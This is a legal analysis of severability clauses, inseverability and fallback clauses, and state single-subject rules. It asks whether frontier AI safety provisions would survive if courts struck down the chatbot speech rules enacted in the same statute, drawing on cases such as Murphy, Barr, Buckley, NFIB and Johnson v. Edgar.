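| One phrase covers both the plan and the speech rule | Plan may fail the grammatical step | Court can separate by function | Court can separate by application | Court can separate by application |
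| Clause stating that the plan should survive without the speech rule | Conclusive on intent | Strong evidence of intent | Strong evidence of intent | Strong evidence of intent |

California is the least predictable in the first situation because its courts have no strong default when the evidence is balanced. The two federal courts that considered the Design Code's notice-and-cure clause disagreed for that reason. Challengers have the hardest task in Connecticut, where section 1-3 creates a presumption of severability even if the statute has no severability clause.

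In the second situation, Cardozo wrote that severance depends on function, not on how a statute divides its sentences and paragraphs. California's grammatical requirement is stricter, although a court there could perhaps avoid it by reforming the text.

### Federal statutes

Federal courts apply their own severability rules to acts of Congress. These rules would govern a federal mixed statute, and state courts often find them persuasive.

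The Supreme Court brought together many of the rules in *Ayotte v. Planned Parenthood of Northern New England* (2006), although that case concerned a state law. The New Hampshire law required doctors to notify a parent before performing an abortion on a minor, with no exception for emergencies that threatened her health but not her life. The Court wanted lower courts to block only the law's unconstitutional applications, if they could, rather than strike down the entire law. A court should invalidate no more than necessary, should not rewrite the statute, and should not choose a remedy that defeats the legislature's intent.

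*Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010) shows how strongly this approach can favor severance. Congress had created a board to supervise accounting firms but made it too hard for the president to control its members. The Court struck down the limits on firing them and kept the board, although the act had no severability clause. It found that the remaining provisions could operate by themselves and that nothing made it "evident" that Congress would have preferred no board at all.

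In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), by contrast, the Court struck down an entire act. The Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act of 1992 barred most states from authorizing sports betting. New Jersey objected, and the Court held that Congress may not give state legislatures such orders. It also struck down the act's other provisions, including one that prohibited private businesses from running sports betting that state law authorized.

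Six justices thought the private ban made no sense alone. *Constitutional Remedies*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that federal law would have made betting illegal where a state allowed it and legal where a state prohibited it. The Court doubted that Congress had ever contemplated "such a weird result". Enforcement would also have failed, because the act relied on lawsuits by the attorney general and sports leagues, which could stop a few violators but not a legal industry operating in many states. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented and would have kept the restrictions on private businesses.

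Under *Murphy*, a frontier provision could fall with the speech rule if its meaning depended on that rule. For example, Congress might require incident reports only from companies whose chatbots were "in compliance with" an invalid content rule. A freestanding duty to report stolen model weights would not depend on the speech rule.

*Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020) is closer to the subject because the defect was a First Amendment violation. Congress banned most robocalls to cell phones in 1991. In 2015 it exempted calls made to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the federal government. Political consultants who wanted to use robocalls argued that the law now favored debt collection over politics and that the entire ban was therefore invalid.

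Six justices agreed that the law discriminated by content and was unconstitutional, but seven thought the remedy was to remove the exemption and keep the ban. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote the lead opinion, relied on a severability clause in the underlying communications statute and on the fact that the ban had worked without the exemption for more than two decades. He wrote that constitutional litigation is "not a game of gotcha against Congress". The consultants won their First Amendment argument but still couldn't make the calls, and debt collectors lost the exemption they had had for five years.

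*Barr* should discourage some challenges to speech rules, since a company that attacks an exemption may end up with a broader rule. It also supports keeping frontier provisions in force. If a First Amendment defect in the exemption in that case did not invalidate the ban it applied to, a defect in a chatbot rule should not invalidate a duty on a different subject.

### The dispute over legislative intent

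Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority in *Murphy* but criticized the usual severability test. He argued that early American courts declined to enforce an unconstitutional provision in the case before them and did not sever statutes. In his view, the modern test makes judges guess how Congress would have voted on a bill it never considered, and leads them to strike down provisions that no one in the case has standing to challenge.

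Judges who ask about intent can reply that if a court removes one provision and automatically enforces the rest, it may leave a law that no legislature would have passed, as *Murphy* illustrates. They can also point out that judges have a good deal of evidence about intent, including a statute's structure and stated purpose. But intent is easiest to determine when the parts are obviously independent, and in those cases it hardly matters. In a close case, lawmakers may have disagreed about severability or never considered it.

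Kavanaugh's position in *Barr* lies between the two. He would follow the text of a severability clause except in very unusual circumstances, and without a clause he would apply a strong presumption that the rest of the law survives. Judges would have much less to guess about, but they would still have to decide whether the remainder can operate as a law.

Declining to enforce a provision, instead of severing it, does not always leave more of a statute in place. In *Barr*, Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Thomas on this point, would have stopped the government from enforcing the robocall ban against the consultants who had sued. He reasoned that the ban itself restricted their speech, and that removing the exemption harmed debt collectors, who were not in the case, without helping the consultants. This approach is simple when one section is invalid by itself, but when two provisions together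 cause the violation, the judge must choose which one not to enforce.

William Baude's *Severability First Principles* treats severability as a question of what the law is. The Constitution displaces any provision that conflicts with it, and judges must enforce the law that remains. What legislators would have wanted matters only if they put it into law, for instance in a clause on what happens if a provision fails. Baude is therefore close to Thomas on hypothetical intent, but he gives lawmakers a clear way to choose a different result. State law also matters on his account, because a state's general rules on severability are part of the law a judge must apply.

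Dorf is more skeptical in *Whither Severability After Murphy v NCAA* (2018). He identifies three approaches among the justices in *Murphy* and suspects that they often choose among these based on their views of the merits. A justice who strongly believes a law is unconstitutional tends to strike down more of it. If he is right, a frontier provision such as whistleblower protection is more likely to survive, because a judge who dislikes a ban on speech need not dislike that protection.

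All three theories would probably preserve a freestanding frontier AI provision. Lawmakers have a reason to want it on its own, an unconstitutional rule elsewhere in the act does not make it unconstitutional, and under Baude's account it would stand unless the legislature had provided otherwise.

### What a severability clause does

A severability clause makes the valid parts of a statute more likely to survive but does not guarantee that they will. In California, the clause creates a presumption of severability. In Connecticut and Illinois, that presumption already exists, so a clause strengthens or repeats it. A missing clause does not create the opposite presumption. NetChoice argued in the Design Code case that it did, and the Ninth Circuit replied that under California law neither the presence nor the absence of a clause is conclusive.

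Federal courts in the early twentieth century were less willing to save the rest of a statute. They presumed that Congress wanted a law to operate as a whole unless a clause indicated otherwise. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court held that labor rules for the coal industry were unconstitutional and struck down the price rules with them, even though the statute had a severability clause. *To Save and Not to Destroy*, a brief on the Affordable Care Act by the advocacy group Constitutional Accountability Center, describes how conservative justices of that era used severability to strike down whole economic regulations. It argues that modern courts should keep the valid parts unless the legislature would have preferred no statute at all.

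Some state courts have also disregarded severability clauses when the parts of a law depended on one another. Utah's highest court called one "ineffective" for this reason in 1965. In *Leavitt*, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished such cases because the two sections at issue in Utah's abortion law could operate separately, and because that law's severability clause was much more specific than the standard kind.

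The wording of a severability clause therefore matters. Most clauses are boilerplate, which lawmakers may include without considering what would happen if a particular section failed. New York State Senate's *Separability clause*, a section of the state's General Business Law, goes a little further by declaring that the legislature would have enacted the rest had it known that part was invalid. The strongest version names the provisions concerned, like the California clause in *Matosantos*. The Safe Models Act could provide that "the legislature would have enacted Section 1 without Section 2". A California court would most likely treat that as settling the legislature's intent, whatever legislators had said in debate.

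Capitol Weekly's *California bills do not need severability clauses* (2026) notes that a growing number of the state's bills include standard severability clauses and argues that they are unnecessary. This is reasonable for standard wording, since California courts would consider severability anyway. A clause about a specific pair of provisions is more useful because it can supply evidence missing from the rest of the statute and its history.

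A severability clause cannot save the rest of a statute if the rest no longer works without the part struck down. If the Safe Models Act required developers to hold a certificate from a board in order to operate, and the court struck down the section creating the board, no one could issue certificates, even if the Act had a severability clause. A judge would have to invent a replacement for the board, and courts generally leave that to the legislature.

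A severability clause also cannot save a provision that is itself unconstitutional. It could protect a duty to publish risk summaries if a dieting ban were struck down, but not if a court ruled that the summaries were compelled opinions. If the drafters had put facts and opinions in separate subsections, the clause might help preserve the factual part. In the 2025 judgment on California's AB 2839, the clause saved nothing because the rest of the act was also invalid.

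### Inseverability and fallback clauses

An inseverability clause is the reverse of a severability clause. If a court strikes down a particular provision, the rest of the act falls with it. Legislators sometimes want one to protect a bargain, so that neither side keeps its half after the other loses. It can be much more powerful than a severability clause. The payment bill in *Matosantos* contained one, and the California Supreme Court held that it ruled out any possibility that the legislature would have wanted the rest of that bill on its own.

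The same bill also contained the severability clause that protected the dissolution of the agencies. The association's supporters argued that the inseverability clause canceled the severability clause. The court disagreed, because an inseverability clause is meant to stop the substantive rules from taking effect, not to erase instructions about what happens when part of the law is invalid. One act can therefore make some provisions depend on each other and keep others independent.

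An inseverability clause can invalidate a whole statute when a court finds only part of it unconstitutional. A 2005 Illinois act capped damages for pain and suffering in medical malpractice cases and also changed the rules on malpractice insurance and the regulation of doctors. The act provided that its parts were "mutually dependent and inseverable". When the Illinois Supreme Court struck down the caps in *Lebron v. Gottlieb Memorial Hospital* (2010), it invalidated the entire act because of that clause. It did not find the other provisions unconstitutional, and the legislature was free to pass them again.

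An inseverability clause would be the worst drafting choice for anyone who wanted to protect a mixed statute's frontier provisions. A successful suit over a chatbot rule could then end unrelated protections for whistleblowers. Illinois's general severability statute would not prevent this, because it does not apply when an act provides otherwise.

A fallback clause instead specifies what replaces a provision that a court strikes down. For example, if a court struck down the dieting ban, the statute might require a notice that a chatbot is not a doctor. Utah's abortion law had a fallback clause that would have restored the 1974 version of a section if the U.S. Supreme Court held the amended version unconstitutional. In *Leavitt*, the Court concluded that this clause presumably applied only if the whole section was invalid, so the clause was no reason to discard the valid part.

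A poorly drafted fallback clause can give a narrow ruling much broader effects. Connecticut created a public financing program for political campaigns in 2005. If a court order limited payments from the fund for long enough in an election year, a clause in the act would suspend the whole program for the affected races and restore the old campaign finance rules, even if the order was not a final judgment. Connecticut General Assembly's *§ 9-717* records that the period was originally 72 hours. Lawmakers extended it to 168 hours in 2006 and to 30 days in April 2010, with 15 days around and after the August primary.

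On July 13, 2010, a federal appeals court held that Connecticut's public campaign financing program violated the First Amendment in one respect: it gave candidates extra money when an opponent or an outside group spent heavily. It was unclear whether, under a clause in the statute, blocking the extra money would shut down the entire program in the middle of a campaign for governor. In *Green Party of Connecticut v. Lenge* (2010), Judge Stefan Underhill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut quoted the appeals court's view that the clause was "far from clear". On August 11, he asked the Connecticut Supreme Court to decide what it meant.

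Two days later, a new law replaced the fallback provisions with an ordinary severability clause. Election Law Society's *An Amendment for One Man* (2010) reports that the program's amendment passed on party lines and provoked a serious debate. A legislature that is in session, or can return quickly, may be able to save a statute this way if it has the votes. But the coalition that passed a mixed statute may no longer exist when a court strikes down the part some of its members cared about most.

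## What happened to earlier statutes that mixed speech rules with other regulation?

In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down indecency rules in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, but the act's telephone and cable rules stayed in force. In 1976 it struck down limits on campaign spending but kept the limits on campaign contributions in the same act.

Both results are encouraging for frontier provisions. The most serious warning comes from the 2012 Affordable Care Act case, which did not involve speech. Four justices would have struck down the entire act, including small provisions that they thought had passed only because of the main ones.

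### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

The Telecommunications Act was 103 pages and mainly promoted competition in local telephone service, multichannel television and broadcasting. Six of its seven titles came out of extensive committee hearings, but members of Congress added the provisions of Title V, the Communications Decency Act, after the hearings had ended or during floor debate. One provision made it a crime to knowingly send an "obscene or indecent" message to anyone under 18. Another banned "patently offensive" sexual material where a minor could see it. Violators faced up to two years in prison.

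Title V also contained Section 230, the immunity for online services that later defeated California's AB 2655. Some House members had offered it as a substitute for the indecency rules because they thought parents could already childproof a computer with commercial software, but Congress enacted both. Justice John Paul Stevens recounts this history in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997).

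Twenty plaintiffs sued on February 8, 1996, immediately after the president signed the Telecommunications Act. Another 27 plaintiffs, including America Online, Microsoft and Apple, later sued as well. They challenged only the act's two bans on exposing minors to indecent or patently offensive material online. A judge partly blocked the first ban a week after the first suit, and a three-judge panel later enjoined both. Neither order affected the act's telephone or cable rules.

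The Supreme Court agreed that the two bans violated the First Amendment, because they would have suppressed a large amount of speech that adults have a right to send and receive. The government asked the Court to save what it could of the bans under the severability clause in the Communications Act of 1934, which they amended. Justice Kavanaugh relied on the same clause in the 2020 robocall case, *Barr*.

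Stevens, writing for the Court, applied the severability clause only once. He deleted the words "or indecent" from the first ban, which left a ban on obscene messages. The plaintiffs had not challenged that part, and the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. He could not trim the second ban in the same way because it had no separate words for unprotected material.

The government also pointed out that the clause covers valid applications of a provision as well as valid provisions. The Court could, for example, have kept the bans only for commercial pornographers. Stevens refused because Congress had given the Court this expedited appeal only for facial challenges, and because the wording of the bans was so open-ended that he could not tell where Congress would have drawn a narrower line. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, would have kept the bans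 where they did not interfere with adults' speech.

The severability dispute in *Reno* was about how much of the speech rules to keep. Nobody had asked the Court to strike down the telephone and cable rules, so it did not have to decide whether they could survive. *Reno* is therefore better evidence about what challengers attack than about severability. The online services that sued had no reason to attack Section 230, which protected them. In 2000 the Court struck down another Title V speech rule, which covered sexually explicit cable channels, and the rest of the act again stayed in force.

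If someone had argued that Section 230 depended on the bans, both sides could have cited the act's history. Congress enacted the two together, which could suggest a bargain. But the sponsors of Section 230 had meant it to replace the bans, so they wanted Section 230 even without them. A frontier AI provision that began as a separate bill would have similar evidence in its favor, although a challenger could reply that the separate bill failed.

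### The Federal Election Campaign Act

An indecency ban has little to do with telephone competition, but the parts of the Federal Election Campaign Act were much more closely connected. *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which reviewed that Act, is therefore a harder test.

Congress passed the Federal Election Campaign Act in 1971 and amended it in 1974. As amended, the act limited an individual's contributions to a candidate to $1,000 per election. It also limited total campaign spending, candidates' spending from their own money, and independent spending by others to support or oppose a candidate. Campaigns had to disclose their donors, and a new Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforced the rules.

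The Supreme Court struck down the spending limits, except for presidential candidates who accept public money. It upheld the contribution limits, the disclosure rules and the public financing of presidential campaigns. As the FEC's *Buckley v. Valeo* explains, the Court thought spending limits directly restricted political speech, while contribution limits guarded against corruption without directly restricting debate. The Court also held that Congress had given itself too large a role in appointing the commissioners.

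The main criticism was that Congress had not chosen the scheme that remained. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), Chief Justice Warren Burger objected that "the whole of this Act is greater than the sum of its parts". Rich candidates could now spend as much of their own money as they liked, while their opponents had to raise money in small donations. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who would have kept the limit on personal spending, described the same imbalance in a footnote to the decision.

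Burger's best evidence was a Senate report on the bill. It warned that the contribution limits would be "virtually meaningless" if Congress did not also control independent spending, because a donor who had reached the limit could buy $100,000 of advertising for the same candidate. Burger could not believe that Congress would have enacted what was left of the act. The act had a severability clause, but he thought it created only a presumption of severability, which the loss of so many central provisions had overcome.

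Burger had a good argument, because lawmakers rarely state so plainly that one rule is useless without another. The Court kept the contribution limits anyway, and he complained that it had considered severability only for the public financing program.

Later events count somewhat against him. Congress amended the act in May 1976 to fix the appointments and kept limits on contributions, which are still in force fifty years later. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) reports that a June 30, 2026, ruling struck down limits on what parties spend in coordination with candidates. That ruling does not affect how much individuals and political action committees may contribute, according to Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination between Political Parties*.

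OPB's *Supreme Court strikes down limits on political party spending* (2026) describes the decision as one of a series of rulings since 2010 that have removed campaign finance rules. Congress could have repealed the remaining limits if it preferred to have none. Its inaction is only weak evidence, though, because repeal takes effort and incumbents may like rules that make it harder to fund a challenger.

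In the hypothetical Safe Models Act, the dieting ban and the duty to publish a catastrophe plan are not connected in this way. If a court struck down the ban, developers would not gain a way around the duty.

The *Buckley* problem is more likely to arise among the frontier provisions themselves. Suppose a court struck down the list of topics that a safety framework must cover but kept the fine for a developer that breaks its own framework. Developers could then avoid fines by promising very little, which no legislature would have intended.

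*Buckley* also shows that a rule can survive a ruling and still go unenforced for a while. The Court delayed the effect of its decision for 30 days, and then until March 22, 1976, so that Congress could reform the FEC. Congress missed the deadline, and the FEC's enforcement powers lapsed from March 23 to May 21, during the presidential primaries. A state that puts one agency in charge of both its frontier AI provisions and its speech rules runs a similar risk if a court finds a legal defect in the agency.

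### The Affordable Care Act as a "Christmas tree"

The Affordable Care Act required most Americans to have health insurance and expanded Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. States that refused the expansion could lose their existing Medicaid funding.

In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), five justices upheld the Affordable Care Act's insurance requirement as a tax. Seven concluded that the act unconstitutionally threatened to take existing Medicaid funds from states that declined to expand the program. Five justices kept the expansion but barred the government from withdrawing those funds. Justices Antonin Scalia, Anthony Kennedy, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito would have struck down the entire act.

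The joint dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), usually called *NFIB*, uses two tests to decide whether the rest of an act survives when part of it is struck down. The remaining provisions must still work as Congress intended, and Congress must have been willing to enact them alone. A court must also strike down any provision that fails either test.

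Much of the dissent concerns provisions that actually depended on each other. For example, Congress reduced its payments to hospitals because it expected them to treat fewer uninsured patients. Without the expansion, hospitals would have lost that money and still had to treat many patients who could not pay. Congress also used $455 billion in savings from Medicare and Medicaid to offset the expansion's $434 billion cost.

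But the act was more than 900 pages long and contained many provisions with no such connection. It gave nursing mothers breaks at work, required chain restaurants to display nutritional information, and extended Medicare to people exposed to asbestos from a mine in Libby, Montana. The dissenters accepted that the restaurant rule would probably work as Congress intended. They would have struck it down anyway, because they saw no reason to believe Congress would have enacted it on its own.

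The dissenters wrote that a minor provision is often "the price paid for support of a major provision". Other provisions are added to a big bill to pass them quickly despite opposition. The dissenters compared such a bill to a Christmas tree and concluded that "when the tree no longer exists the ornaments are superfluous".

The restaurant rule resembles a frontier provision in a mixed statute. It works by itself, it makes companies publish information, and it passed as a small part of a much larger bill. If courts adopted the dissent's approach, a developer could collect sponsors' statements that the frontier section needed the popular rules on children to pass, and use them to argue that the rules should be struck down together.

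### How the argument has fared

Five justices rejected the dissenters' remedy. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Court must leave the rest of an act intact unless it is "evident" that Congress would not have wanted it. The states argued that Congress had enacted the rest assuming that every state would join the expansion. Roberts agreed that Congress had probably assumed this, but he did not believe it would have wanted the whole act to fall just because some states might decline.

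The Affordable Care Act had no severability clause, but in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), Roberts relied on the one in the chapter of federal law that contains Medicaid. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, thought the Medicaid expansion was valid as written but still supported the remedy. She wrote that courts should try to "conserve, not destroy" a legislature's main objective.

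Roberts did not have to answer the Christmas-tree argument directly, because in his view both of the act's main parts remained. The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court below, had come closer to answering it when it held the insurance requirement unconstitutional but left the rest of the act intact, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the case.

Roberts and the dissenters disagreed mainly about what to do when nobody knows how Congress would have voted. The dissenters thought judges had "no reliable basis for knowing" which minor provisions would have passed on their own, so they would have struck down all of them. Roberts treated a lack of clear evidence as a reason to leave a provision in force. The two federal courts that considered the notice-and-cure clause in California's Design Code disagreed in much the same way.

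The dissenters chose their default because keeping a provision that could never have passed alone leaves the country with a law Congress did not choose, while Congress can pass a provision again if a court strikes it down. But striking down a valid rule also produces a result nobody voted for, and Congress may lack the votes to restore it. The case for the default is also weaker for a long act, because the more unrelated subjects an act covers, the less the loss of one provision changes the others.

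The dissenters wanted to strike down the act's minor provisions only because they thought both of its central parts were invalid. A court that struck down one chatbot rule in a long statute would have invalidated far less. In the Telecommunications Act, the speech rules were themselves minor provisions. The frontier provision most at risk would be a single section in an act mostly about children online, and even that section could fall on the dissenters' reasoning only if a court struck down most of the rules on children.

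Later Supreme Court decisions give the bargain argument little support. The Court struck down an entire act in *Murphy*, the sports-betting case, because the remainder would have worked so strangely, not because members of Congress had traded votes. Dorf, in *Whither Severability After Murphy v NCAA*, thought Ginsburg's dissent was closer to the Court's earlier practice than the majority opinion, but warned that the majority's approach could become dominant. Two years after *Murphy*, the Court kept the robocall ban in *Barr*, and in *California v. Texas* it did not reach severability.

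The *NFIB* dissent's treatment of the restaurant rule also depends on a guess about what Congress would have done. Thomas, one of the four dissenters, later criticized this kind of guess in *Murphy*.

Fish (2015), in *Severability as Conditionality*, starts from the *NFIB* dissent and treats severability as a question of whether the legislature made one provision conditional on another. Under this approach, courts would not ask about vote trading, because a deal that lawmakers never wrote into the statute would not count as a condition. Lawmakers can write in a condition by adding an inseverability clause.

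The rest of the statute survived in all three cases, but three famous Supreme Court cases cannot show how often that happens. All three also concern federal law, while most disputes over a state's frontier provisions would depend on state severability rules. Only *Buckley* required the Court to separate substantive rules that Congress had meant to work together. Nobody in *Reno* asked the Court to strike down the telephone rules, and in *NFIB* the Court limited one use of a provision without removing any text.

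Cases that went the other way are also easy to find, including *Murphy* and the Illinois decisions that struck down whole acts on personal-injury and malpractice suits. Fish discusses state statutes and state courts as well as federal cases, but does so to develop a theory of severability rather than to count outcomes. To estimate reliably how often the rest of a broad statute survives, researchers would need to count the rulings against one part of such a statute, including the less famous ones. The three cases do show that striking down a speech rule does not automatically invalidate the rest of an act, even when Congress passed everything together.

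### Would lawmakers have preferred part to nothing?

In California, a challenger would have to show more than that a frontier provision could pass only as part of a package. Under the state's volitional test, courts ask whether lawmakers would have preferred the remaining provisions to no law at all. The *NFIB* dissenters quoted a federal version of that question, but for the restaurant rule they asked whether Congress would have enacted it independently, a question that can have a different answer.

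Suppose that in a legislature of 100 members, 45 want to require developers to publish catastrophe plans, 35 are opposed and 20 don't care. The bill dies because the leadership gives the time to something more popular. The next year its sponsors combine it with the dieting ban, and the package passes. The catastrophe plan requirement would not have become law without the ban, but more members would rather have it than nothing than would rather have nothing. A California court that strikes down the ban should therefore keep the requirement.

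Now suppose that only 35 members want to require the plans and 65 are opposed, but 30 of the opponents vote for the package because they badly want the dieting ban. If a court strikes down only the ban, the plan requirement remains, even though 65 members would have preferred no law to that requirement alone. The challenger then has a strong argument for striking down the requirement too, and could win in California unless the statute has a clause stating that the requirement should survive without the ban.

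The public record may not show which of these happened. A sponsor who tells a reporter that the bill "needed the children's provisions to pass" could be describing either. The result may then depend on who has to prove what, as it did in the Design Code case.

Sponsors can also create better evidence before a suit begins. A committee vote for the frontier provision alone would help show that members wanted it for its own sake. The separate frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois help a little, since all three legislatures passed them without a dieting ban to attract votes. But those laws are weaker evidence about a legislature that chose to combine the two.

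Putting the frontier rules in a separate act would weaken the bargain argument but not rule it out, because the two California bills in *Matosantos* were also separate. A challenger could try the argument again if two companion bills had no clause like the one that decided that case and legislators had openly traded votes on one bill for votes on the other.

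## Can a statute be struck down for covering too many subjects?

Most state constitutions limit each bill to a single subject. A challenger can use this rule against a statute that combines frontier AI rules with rules on speech, without showing that any provision violates the First Amendment. In some states, a successful challenge can invalidate the whole statute.

The single-subject rule mainly targets logrolling, in which supporters of several minority proposals combine them to make a majority, and riders, which are provisions that could not pass alone and that legislators attach to a bill that will pass anyway. *The Single-Subject Rule* (Briffault, 2019) counts 43 state constitutions with some version of the rule, nearly always alongside a requirement that a bill's title express its subject. The federal Constitution has no such rule, so Congress can combine frontier AI provisions with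 rules on any other subject.

The states most relevant to AI law differ a good deal:

| State | Rule for an ordinary bill | What a violation puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| California | One subject, expressed in the title | If the title omits a subject, only that part |
| Colorado | One subject, clearly expressed in the title | If the title omits a subject, only that part |
| Illinois | One subject | The whole act |
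| Minnesota | One subject, expressed in the title | Usually the unrelated provision |
| Texas | One subject, but courts may not void a law for a poor title | The constitution does not specify |
| New York | None; the rule covers only private and local bills | Nothing |
| Connecticut | None | Nothing |

Connecticut's mixed statute is therefore safe from a single-subject challenge, and New York could add chatbot rules to the RAISE Act without exposing it to one. The California and Colorado constitutions void only the part of a statute that its title leaves out, but they do not specify a remedy when the title names two unrelated subjects.

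### Is "artificial intelligence" one subject?

How much a single subject can cover depends on how generally it is described. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court observed in 1895 that any two subjects can be "brought into a common focus" from far enough away, and the Michigan Supreme Court has pointed out that almost any statute could be split into several bills. Courts have accepted education, transportation and utilities as single subjects. Maryland's highest court thought the general regulation of corporations was too broad, and the Pennsylvania Supreme Court rejected "municipalities". Courts in Minnesota and Illinois have disagreed about "public safety", which Minnesota accepted and Illinois rejected.

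Most courts also require a statute's provisions to be germane, or relevant, to each other or to a general subject. Texas requires them to relate at least indirectly to the same general subject and to have a mutual connection, while Illinois courts look for a "natural and logical connection". Briffault doubts that any principle explains all the decisions.

"Artificial intelligence" would probably count as a single subject in most states. Rules on catastrophic risk, deepfakes and chatbots all regulate one technology, so they are more closely connected than the provisions of many education laws. A challenger would reply that AI is too broad a subject, like "corporations", and this argument will get stronger as more businesses use AI, since a bill about AI could then cover hiring, medicine and policing. A health warning on social media fits less well under "artificial intelligence", although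 sponsors could point out that algorithms select the posts.

"Online safety" easily covers chatbots and social media, but not a typical frontier provision. An engineer who warns that a model could help someone make nerve gas is worried about an offline attack. The state would have to rely on the word "safety", and the Illinois Supreme Court has already refused to accept that word as enough to unite a statute's provisions. Legislators who want to combine these rules would do better with a title about artificial intelligence. A title that names both AI and online safety invites the objection that the legislature itself counted two subjects.

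### *Johnson v. Edgar*

In March 1995, an eight-page bill in the Illinois Senate would have made prisoners repay the cost of their imprisonment. The House added 13 amendments on subjects such as cannabis and weapons in schools. A committee of both chambers then replaced the entire text with more than 200 pages and renamed it "An Act in relation to public safety". The final act provided for notifying communities about child sex offenders living nearby, put a fee on fuel, and let employers monitor some of their workers' conversations. Bilandic (1997) recounts this history in *Johnson v. Edgar*.

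The governor signed the act on December 13, and the Illinois AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, sued two days later over the monitoring of workers. The owner of an aviation business sued over the fuel fee. Neither suit was mainly about sex offenders, but the Illinois Supreme Court struck down the sex offender provisions along with the rest of the act. The state argued that everything in the act concerned public safety, but the court replied that accepting such a "tortured connection" would leave the single-subject rule with no force. The court wanted to stop legislators from "passing unpopular measures on the backs of popular ones", which is close to the political case for adding frontier provisions to a bill on children and chatbots.

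Striking down a whole statute for covering too many subjects is more dangerous to a frontier provision than a typical First Amendment ruling. A social media company harmed only by a warning label rule ordinarily has no standing to challenge a whistleblower rule. In Illinois, if the same statute contained both rules and they were different subjects, the company's suit could invalidate both.

A challenger can also wait until the state enforces the statute. In *People v. Olender* (2005), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of tax charges because a 1994 act "in relation to government regulation" had violated the single-subject rule. The defendants raised the problem only after the state had charged them. An AI developer facing a fine could presumably do the same, years after the legislature passed the bill.

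### Minnesota's omnibus bill

Minnesota's Supreme Court also voided an entire act under its single-subject rule in 1919, but later called that remedy "draconian". In *Associated Builders v. Ventura* (2000), it struck down a wage rule for school construction that legislators had added to a tax bill, but kept the rest of the law. Two justices disagreed with that remedy. One thought the whole law was void, and the other saw no violation but thought that a violation would void the whole law.

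A much larger bill tested that approach. On the last day of its 2024 session, the legislature passed a law of about 1,400 pages whose title began "the operation and financing of state government". Its subjects included abortion, combat sports, vaccines, and pay for Uber and Lyft drivers. It also banned binary triggers, which fire one shot when the shooter pulls the trigger and another when the shooter releases it. The Minnesota Gun Owners Caucus sued, asking the court to strike down the whole law or at least the trigger ban. The state conceded that the ban was not germane to the subject in the title.

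The trial judge, Leonardo Castro, removed only the ban. He wrote that if there had ever been a time to invalidate an entire law, "that time is now", but he followed the Supreme Court's preference for severance. The state's Court of Appeals shared his concern and affirmed on May 26, 2026, in a nonprecedential opinion, *Minnesota Gun Owners Caucus vs. Tim Walz, et al* (Larkin, 2026). According to the Minnesota Gun Owners Caucus, the state did not seek further review, so the ruling is final.

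On the same day, the health insurer UnitedHealth lost its challenge to another part of the same law. The Court of Appeals accepted that "many" of the law's provisions related to state government and concluded that this seemed to be enough under the Supreme Court's latest precedent. MPR News' *Minnesota's appeals court won't reinstate law that banned gun trigger mechanism* (2026) reports that Judge Kevin Ross agreed with the result but wrote separately "to mourn the loss of the state Constitution's single-subject clause".

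Minnesota's approach protects most of a mixed statute but not necessarily its frontier provisions. If a court strikes down a chatbot rule under the First Amendment, severance leaves an unrelated whistleblower section in force. Under the single-subject rule, the court instead removes the unrelated section. A developer could therefore challenge a whistleblower section in an online safety bill directly, and every rule about children would stay in force even if the challenge succeeded.

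### Why a severability clause helps less

In Illinois, a single-subject violation invalidates the entire act, because the defect is in how the legislature passed it. A severability clause cannot save any provision, since the legislature passed the clause in the same defective way.

A court willing to sever must decide which subject to keep. Minnesota courts can look at the statute's title. Pennsylvania's highest court has called the search for a bill's main purpose "an untenable exercise in conjecture" when the bill has picked up many unrelated subjects during passage. Even a clause naming the frontier provisions as the part to keep would not guarantee that they survive, because the single-subject rule limits what legislators may do even when their intent is clear.

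The argument for voiding the whole act is partly about deterrence. If a court removes only the challenged provision, legislators lose little by combining subjects because they may keep most of what they passed. But voiding everything harms people who relied on unrelated provisions, and it may not deter legislators much. Oklahoma's Supreme Court has enforced the single-subject rule more strictly than most, yet in 2010 it complained of "growing weary of admonishing the Legislature".

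Separate bills avoid the problem unless legislators make one contingent on another. In *Wirtz v. Quinn* (2011), a lower court had voided one act under the single-subject rule and three more because they were expressly contingent on it. The Illinois Supreme Court reversed, finding that video gambling, truck weight limits and a study of the lottery all helped to carry out or pay for a construction program. A frontier act that takes effect only if a chatbot act does would still risk being voided along with it.

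### Passing the law again

Legislatures can usually fix a single-subject violation by passing the provisions again in separate bills. Illinois did this for much of the 1995 act in 1996. The new laws did not make *Johnson v. Edgar* moot, partly because some provisions had not been replaced and most of the replacements took effect later than the originals. The legislature validated the fuel fees the state had already collected, but it could not validate the old act itself.

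A gap like that would harm incident reporting in much the same way as an agreed pause in enforcement. The Minnesota Legislature's one-section draft, *A bill for an act relating to public safety* (2025), shows how hard a gap is to close. It would have re-enacted the trigger ban "retroactively and without interruption" from January 2025, but it would have applied only to crimes committed after it took effect.

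Re-enactment also requires votes. Minnesota Democrats tried to restore the trigger ban in 2026 and failed.

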